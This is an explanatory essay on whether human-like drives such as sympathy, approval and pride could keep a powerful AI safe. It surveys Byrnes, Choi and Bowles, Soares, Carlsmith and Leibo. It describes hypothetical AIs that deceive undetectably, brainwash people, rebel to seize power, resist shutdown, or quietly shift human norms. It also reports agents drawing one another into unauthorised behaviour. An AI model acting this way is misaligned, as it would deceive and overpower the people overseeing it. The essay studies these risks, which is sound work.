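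A loving upbringing wouldn't make up for an agent's having the wrong drives. Chimpanzees raised affectionately in people's homes did not grow up to have human values. An agent that keeps learning will also keep changing after it leaves its teachers, as grown children do.

### Who counts

An AI with the right kind of sympathy could still direct it at the wrong things. Byrnes worries that such an AI might be as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria, or care so much about teddy bears that it gives them resources people need.

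The inborn detectors in his theory, which respond to signs of another person, reliably respond to family members and not to bacteria, but people vary a lot in how they respond to what lies in between. Some people care about the feelings of flies. Someone who thinks of bees as little machines may start to care about them after reading an essay or finding that their friends care.

Culture may shift the boundary even further. Byrnes speculates that realistic images seemed alive to adults in the ancient Near East until around 1300–800 BC, which might explain why Mesopotamians fed and dressed the statues of their gods and took them to visit other statues. If he is right, the same inborn detectors have produced very different results in different societies.

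An artificial agent might also care only about its own kind. The agents in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* weighted others' rewards by the proportion of genes they shared. People share no genes with such an agent, so it would give their welfare no weight. Byrnes's proposal to tune an AI's detectors to people avoids this problem at first, but the AI could later change its mind about who matters, as people do about whether bees matter.

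Programmers could try to prevent such changes by locking in the AI's values. Byrnes argues that locked values rule out moral progress and may fail when technology or the AI's understanding changes, but that if the values aren't locked, nobody can predict what the AI will eventually want. He finds both options intuitively unacceptable but leans towards leaving values open, because human societies already work that way and an AI could use foresight to protect the values it considers important. The comparison with human societies is only partly reassuring, because people can usually resist someone of similar ability whose values change in a dangerous way, but they might not be able to resist a powerful AI.

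### When nobody can catch the agent

Many people behave well partly because others might find out if they didn't. In Köster's berry world, for example, eating a taboo berry earned an agent 4 points and a punishment took away 35, so breaking the taboo was worthwhile only if the chance of punishment was below 4/35, or about 11%. An agent that could outrun or disarm its neighbours might easily reduce its chance of punishment below that level.

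Byrnes examines this problem in a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist, who both represent his own thoughts. The pessimist first argues that a powerful AI that desired admiration could brainwash people into admiring it, then alter their brains so that they could admire it even more. Byrnes's own honesty may be no safer as a model. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed, but this affects him only because there is at least a slight chance of it happening. A superintelligent AI could think of lies that nobody would ever detect.

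The optimist replies that Approval Reward, the drive to be liked and admired, also produces pride, which doesn't need a real audience. People can care about how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and they have nothing to gain from brainwashing a character who doesn't exist. Byrnes also notices that he worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, and that he will disagree with people in public when he knows they will think less of him. If he were mainly afraid of disapproval, we would expect the opposite in both cases. He concludes that his main motive is pride in being honest and correct.

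The pessimist doubts that pride can last without some real approval and some real chance of being caught. People often behave badly or irrationally when they are isolated or have unchecked power. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's opinion, stayed fairly sane and humble. The optimist adds that even if people need occasional contact with reality to stay decent, programmers might be able to remove that need from an AI. Lee is weak evidence because he was never more capable than everyone around him combined, as a superintelligent AI might be.

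Byrnes thinks good motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the AI acquires them in the right way. He illustrates two possible ways with Bob, who becomes proud of his knowledge of wine. Bob may admire people who love wine and want to be like them. Or he may love wine first, come to admire others who share his enthusiasm, and then feel proud of being that sort of person.

If an AI learns honesty in the first way, from people it admires, it may instead learn to seek their approval by any means, because they will sometimes approve of answers that only seem honest. Seeming honest is also easier to learn because it immediately affects how people react. Byrnes prefers the second way, in which programmers would make the AI dislike confusion and enjoy understanding things. This might develop into pride in telling others the truth, which is how he believes his own scrupulous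 honesty developed.

His favourite plan is for such an AI to study the dangers from future AIs and tell people what it finds, although he expects even this plan to fail. It is particularly uncertain whether an AI that enjoys the truth would also tell it, since plenty of people love to understand things and still lie when it suits them.

A reader of Byrnes's notes suggested making the AI averse to risk instead, so that it would accept a small, certain payment rather than gamble on seizing power. Byrnes replied with an example in which the AI can either rebel, with a 50% chance of success, or give people honest advice on how to stop a dangerous rival AI. If the rebellion fails or people ignore the advice, the rival destroys everything. If people are less than 50% likely to follow the advice, rebelling is both more likely to succeed and more rewarding if it does, so the AI has no reason to choose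 honest advice, however much it dislikes risk.

The process that made humans cooperative may not make an AI kind to people either. A comment on *The curious case of pretty good human inner outer alignment* draws on the work of Skyrms, who attributes human niceness partly to the way genes spread geographically. Cooperative individuals tended to live near others like themselves and to meet them repeatedly. Wang's players benefited similarly from being matched by cooperativeness. A powerful AI would not have evolved alongside people, and would have little reason to expect their choices to match its own. This is a good argument against expecting kindness towards people to evolve in an AI by itself, but a weaker one against kindness that designers build in, because an inborn drive can persist after the conditions that favoured it have gone.

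A simulation could test part of this disagreement. Researchers could raise agents among equals until they followed a norm, then make one immune to punishment while it continued to learn. If the immune agent still followed the norm after many more episodes, fear of punishment could not be the reason.

### Pleasure that nobody asked for

Sympathy Reward makes an agent want others to feel pleasure and not to suffer. Byrnes thinks a superintelligent AI with only this drive might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin, or even kill everyone and fill the universe with "hedonium", a hypothetical material that experiences as much pleasure as possible. Either outcome would satisfy the drive, but hardly anyone would choose it.

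He believes that Approval Reward holds sympathy back in people by leading them to respect what others want, follow norms and take pride in being decent. His pessimist doubts that this restraint would last in an AI. An AI that wanted to fill the world with pleasure and also to follow social norms might gradually change the norms until they permitted its plan. This resembles a problem that AI safety researchers call the nearest unblocked strategy, in which an agent blocked by a rule finds a similar route to its goal that the rule doesn't cover.

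The optimist answers that an AI's wish to be decent can also concern the future. The AI would notice that it was slowly manipulating human culture, and its wish to be decent would give it a reason to stop. Human norms drift because nobody is in charge of them, whereas a single powerful AI could plan to prevent this. The pessimist calls this inconsistent, since the wish to be decent was supposed to be safe because it didn't aim at distant outcomes. The optimist replies that Approval Reward produces both desires about how to act now and desires about distant outcomes. An AI might take pride in its whole life story, which includes cooperating with people now and helping to bring about a good future.

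The optimist also argues that some intermediate strength of sympathy must work. Sympathy overwhelms everything else if it is strong enough and has no effect if it is weak enough, so at some strength in between it should influence the AI without taking over. The pessimist mostly accepts this but points out that nobody knows what that strength is.

A made-up example suggests a further difficulty, which is that the right setting may depend on how powerful the AI is. Suppose its reward is

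reward = w × pleasure it causes + approval − effort

where w is the strength of its sympathy. It can do nothing, help someone in a small way that nobody notices, or force pleasure on people against their wishes. Helping causes 2 units of pleasure. Forced pleasure brings disapproval of −4. Either action takes 0.5 units of effort. With w at 0.3, the rewards are:

| Option | AI that can force 10 units of pleasure | AI that can force 100 units |
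|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Help unnoticed | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Force pleasure on people | −1.5 | 25.5 |

The weaker AI helps at any sympathy setting between 0.25 and 0.5. No setting works for the stronger AI, because sympathy has to be above 0.25 to make helping worthwhile, but above about 0.04 the AI prefers forced pleasure to helping. Programmers who tested the weaker AI would see only good behaviour. The optimist could reply that disapproval should grow with the size of the offence. That would help, but the programmers would have to make it grow at least as fast as the AI's abilities.

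Byrnes concludes that, contrary to the pessimist's view, the problem is solvable in principle, though it could still occur in practice. The pessimist also suspects that humans may pursue pleasure above all else in the very long run. If so, human-like drives would not be a safe model even for humans.

### How altruism and war can evolve together

Byrnes would leave spite out of an AI's drives, but researchers who evolve their agents don't choose the drives directly. In a simulation from *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007), selection produced generosity within groups together with hostility to outsiders.

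The simulation had 20 groups of foragers, each with 26 members per generation. One gene determines whether a forager is altruistic, and another determines whether it is tolerant of other groups or parochial (hostile to them). An altruist gives up 0.01 to contribute 0.02 to its group, which all 26 members share equally. Its own share of that contribution is less than 0.001, so it would be better off not contributing.

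Groups meet in pairs once per generation. In a peaceful meeting, each tolerant forager gains 0.001 for every tolerant member of the other group, and parochial foragers gain nothing. If half of a forager's own group are altruists and half of the other group are tolerant, the payoffs are:

| Type | Share of group benefit | Contribution | Gain from other group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerant non-altruist | 0.010 | 0 | 0.013 | 0.023 |
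| Tolerant altruist | 0.010 | −0.010 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Parochial non-altruist | 0.010 | 0 | 0 | 0.010 |
| Parochial altruist | 0.010 | −0.010 | 0 | 0 |

Within a group, then, selection works against both altruism and parochialism, and most strongly against foragers with both. War can reverse this. The chance that a meeting is hostile is

1 − (tolerant share of group 1 × tolerant share of group 2)

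so two groups that are each half tolerant have a 75% chance of a hostile meeting. Only parochial altruists fight, because the others are either friendly to outsiders or unwilling to risk their lives for the group. The chance that hostility turns into war equals the difference between the two groups' shares of fighters, since evenly matched groups avoid battle.

Suppose fighters make up 70% of one group and 40% of the other. A hostile meeting has a 30% chance of becoming a war, in which 14% of the fighters on each side die. If the stronger group wins, the weaker one also loses 2.5 × 30%, or 75%, of its survivors. The winners' offspring then fill the empty places in both groups. If the stronger group doesn't win, the war is a draw and only fighters die.

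Over many thousands of generations, the population spent most of its time near one of two states:

| | Peaceful state | Warlike state |
|---|---|---|
| Altruists | about 15% | about 85% |
| Parochials | about 15% | about 85% |
| Both altruistic and parochial | 4% | two-thirds |
| Hostile meetings between groups | 24% | three-quarters |

Neither altruism nor parochialism could spread without the other. A parochial altruist would usually have more offspring if it stopped fighting, even though its group would then be more likely to lose. But wars mostly occur between unequal groups, so a fighter's group usually has more fighters than its opponent and wins. The rest of the winning group, many of them also parochial altruists, receive the benefits of victory.

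Even in the warlike state, only about 3.6% of the population died in war in each generation, less than a third of the figure that Choi and Bowles take from archaeological and ethnographic evidence. Wars were most common when parochial altruists made up 40% to 70% of the population, because groups were then more often unequal. The change from peace to war could take fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. Larger groups and more migration made groups more alike, which reduced both war deaths and the number of parochial altruists.

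Choi and Bowles say that nobody has found such genes in people. They show only that a genetic tendency to war, if one exists, could have evolved together with altruism in this way. They also note that teaching and experience can redirect or override human parochialism, and that the model would need to include cultural learning before anyone could use it to draw conclusions about people today.

The result is still a warning for anyone who wants to evolve kind agents. Agents that evolve in competing groups may be generous to their own group but hostile to outsiders, who could include people. Researchers would miss this hostility if they measured only how agents treat their own group.

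Researchers can avoid the conditions that produced hostility in Choi and Bowles's model. They could keep groups from fighting, for instance, or move agents between groups more often. In this model, however, removing war would also remove most of the altruism and leave tolerant agents that do little for anyone. Other simulations suggest that altruism doesn't always require conflict between groups. Wang's players became cooperative without any such conflict when they shared a reward network or met partners of similar cooperativeness. Choi and Bowles deliberately left out selective migration, another way for altruism to spread, to isolate the effect of war. Their model therefore shows only one way that altruism can arise, in which hostility accompanies it.

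### Would an AI keep its kindness?

In *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), Nate Soares gives four reasons for rejecting the hope that training an AI among other agents will naturally make it kind.

Agents could get the benefits of kindness without being kind. Our ancestors probably left more offspring because kindness helped them form alliances, but an agent could win allies through a reputation for honesty, or by making its thoughts easy to inspect. In the norm simulations, for example, Vinitsky's agents cooperated without kindness, behaving well to avoid being zapped.

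He also argues that human kindness depends on many details, such as how far people adopt each other's goals, how long their patience lasts and which kinds of cheating make them angry. These details would probably be different in a very different mind, and people might not recognise the result as kindness.

His third reason is that empathy may depend on how the human brain works. People may understand others with the same machinery they use to understand themselves, so that imagining someone else's pain is slightly painful. An AI that modelled people with separate machinery might predict their pain perfectly without feeling any of it.

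Finally, Soares expects an AI to examine its own motives and resolve conflicts between them. It might notice that its kindness applies only when a smiling person is in front of its camera. A person who noticed the same thing about themselves might extend their kindness to people out of sight, but the AI might get rid of its kindness. Small differences in how a mind resolves such conflicts could have large effects. Soares compares this to someone who enjoys mocking outsiders but has slight doubts about it and gives it up after enough reflection.

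The first three reasons are strongest against the idea that kindness will emerge by itself. One reply to Soares comes from a reviewer of work on shard theory, which studies how values form through learning during a mind's lifetime. The reviewer agrees that repeating human evolution would be a doomed plan, but argues that it is also unnecessary because engineers could study the finished design of the human mind instead. If empathy requires an AI to model others with the same circuits it uses for itself, engineers should build it that way. Yoshida and Man's agents already do something similar when they learn to recognise their own needs and then apply this knowledge to a partner.

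Soares's argument about reflection is harder to answer, because it applies to designed drives too. The reviewer replies that an AI which already values altruism, and approves of valuing it, will try not to resolve its conflicts in ways that destroy that value. But the AI has to reach that point first, and the reviewer admits that making a value permanent before the AI starts to revise itself won't be easy. The simulated agents can't help settle this, because none of them can examine and rewrite its own reward function.

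### Safe motives that are not human

If kindness is so hard to reproduce, it might be better to aim for something else, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in an essay in his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He is responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that current training methods will give AIs a tangle of strange drives, with catastrophic results.

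Carlsmith agrees that the drives may well be strange. He also accepts that slightly wrong values would be disastrous in an AI that used all its power to shape the distant future. But he would instead build an AI that follows instructions and rejects what he calls rogue options, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. Such an AI needs the right attitude to its own actions, but not the right vision of the future.

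He thinks this allows more room for error. He imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout the AI's training but differs in some unusual cases. If the AI never encounters those cases, or if the difference is harmless when it does, the AI can still be safe. People's ideas of honesty also differ slightly, yet they manage to trust one another.

Carlsmith uses pictures of cats to explain why some errors matter more than others. A program with a slightly odd idea of a cat can still sort photographs reliably, but if it searches for the most cat-like image possible, it may find something that doesn't look like a cat at all. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's agent had the second problem when it maximised a faulty prediction of approval and ended up moving in loops. Carlsmith hopes that an AI would use a rule such as "don't lie" to sort actions into acceptable and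 unacceptable, rather than try to be as honest as possible.

Carlsmith recognises two main problems. An AI with a long-term goal may find a way around its rules, as Byrnes's pessimist also fears. The AI must also give its rules the right weight. If it cares too little about honesty, it will lie when enough is at stake, but if it treats honesty as absolute, it may be so cautious about breaking the rule that it is useless. Carlsmith therefore wants people to limit what an AI can do as well as what it wants to do. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely only on the motives of AIs smarter than people.

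Part of his optimism comes from how well AI systems had behaved in situations outside their training. That evidence now looks weaker, because METR has reported that agents under test drew one another into unauthorised behaviour. Carlsmith's argument also challenges anyone who hopes to make AI safe by raising it like a person. He points out that, on the standard argument about AI takeover, even an AI with perfect values would take control, because it could then do more good. Human-like care for others would not stop it, but a firm refusal to seize power might.

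### Living together without shared values

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) question whether shared values should be the goal. They argue that human societies work even though their members want different things and no amount of discussion will make them agree. Societies stay stable because they have ways to prevent and resolve conflict, particularly a common sense of what is appropriate. Trying to give AI the "right" values might impose one group's values on everyone else.

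Their theory is based on conventions, which they define as patterns of behaviour that people reproduce because of precedent. A norm exists when a convention among strangers leads them to approve of some behaviour or disapprove of its opposite. Some norms are explicit, like laws. Others, such as how close to stand to someone during a conversation, are hard to put into words. Appropriate behaviour also depends on the setting, so a program that helps write comedy should behave differently from one that answers customers' complaints.

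Leibo and colleagues return to an example from 2016 to show how AI has changed. A cleaning robot should throw away a sweet wrapper but keep a mobile phone someone left behind. Researchers once thought it would be very hard to write a reward function that captured all such common-sense exceptions. A language model already has the information that people want their phones back, and its owner can simply tell it to behave as a human cleaner would. They think such a system is more likely to fail by forgetting its role than by ruthlessly pursuing a goal.

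This approach avoids several of the earlier problems. An agent that follows the conventions of a hospital doesn't need to feel sympathy for the patients, so it doesn't matter whether it has human emotions. It also doesn't need a theory of the best possible future, which it might then try to impose.

An agent that follows conventions has to know what they are. In NormGym, GPT-5.6 Sol usually behaved well when someone told it the norm, but it succeeded less than half the time when it had to discover the norm for itself. Conventions can also be bad. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that the same processes can stabilise harmful behaviour, and Köster's agents enforced a pointless taboo just as they enforced a useful one. A group could have a convention of hostility to outsiders.

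The imbalance of power is a more serious problem. Norms in this theory depend on approval and disapproval, which work best when community members can affect one another. People can correct a chatbot that behaves inappropriately by retraining it or switching it off. If an AI became too powerful for anyone to correct, it would follow human conventions only if it had a reason of its own, such as habit, pride or concern for people.
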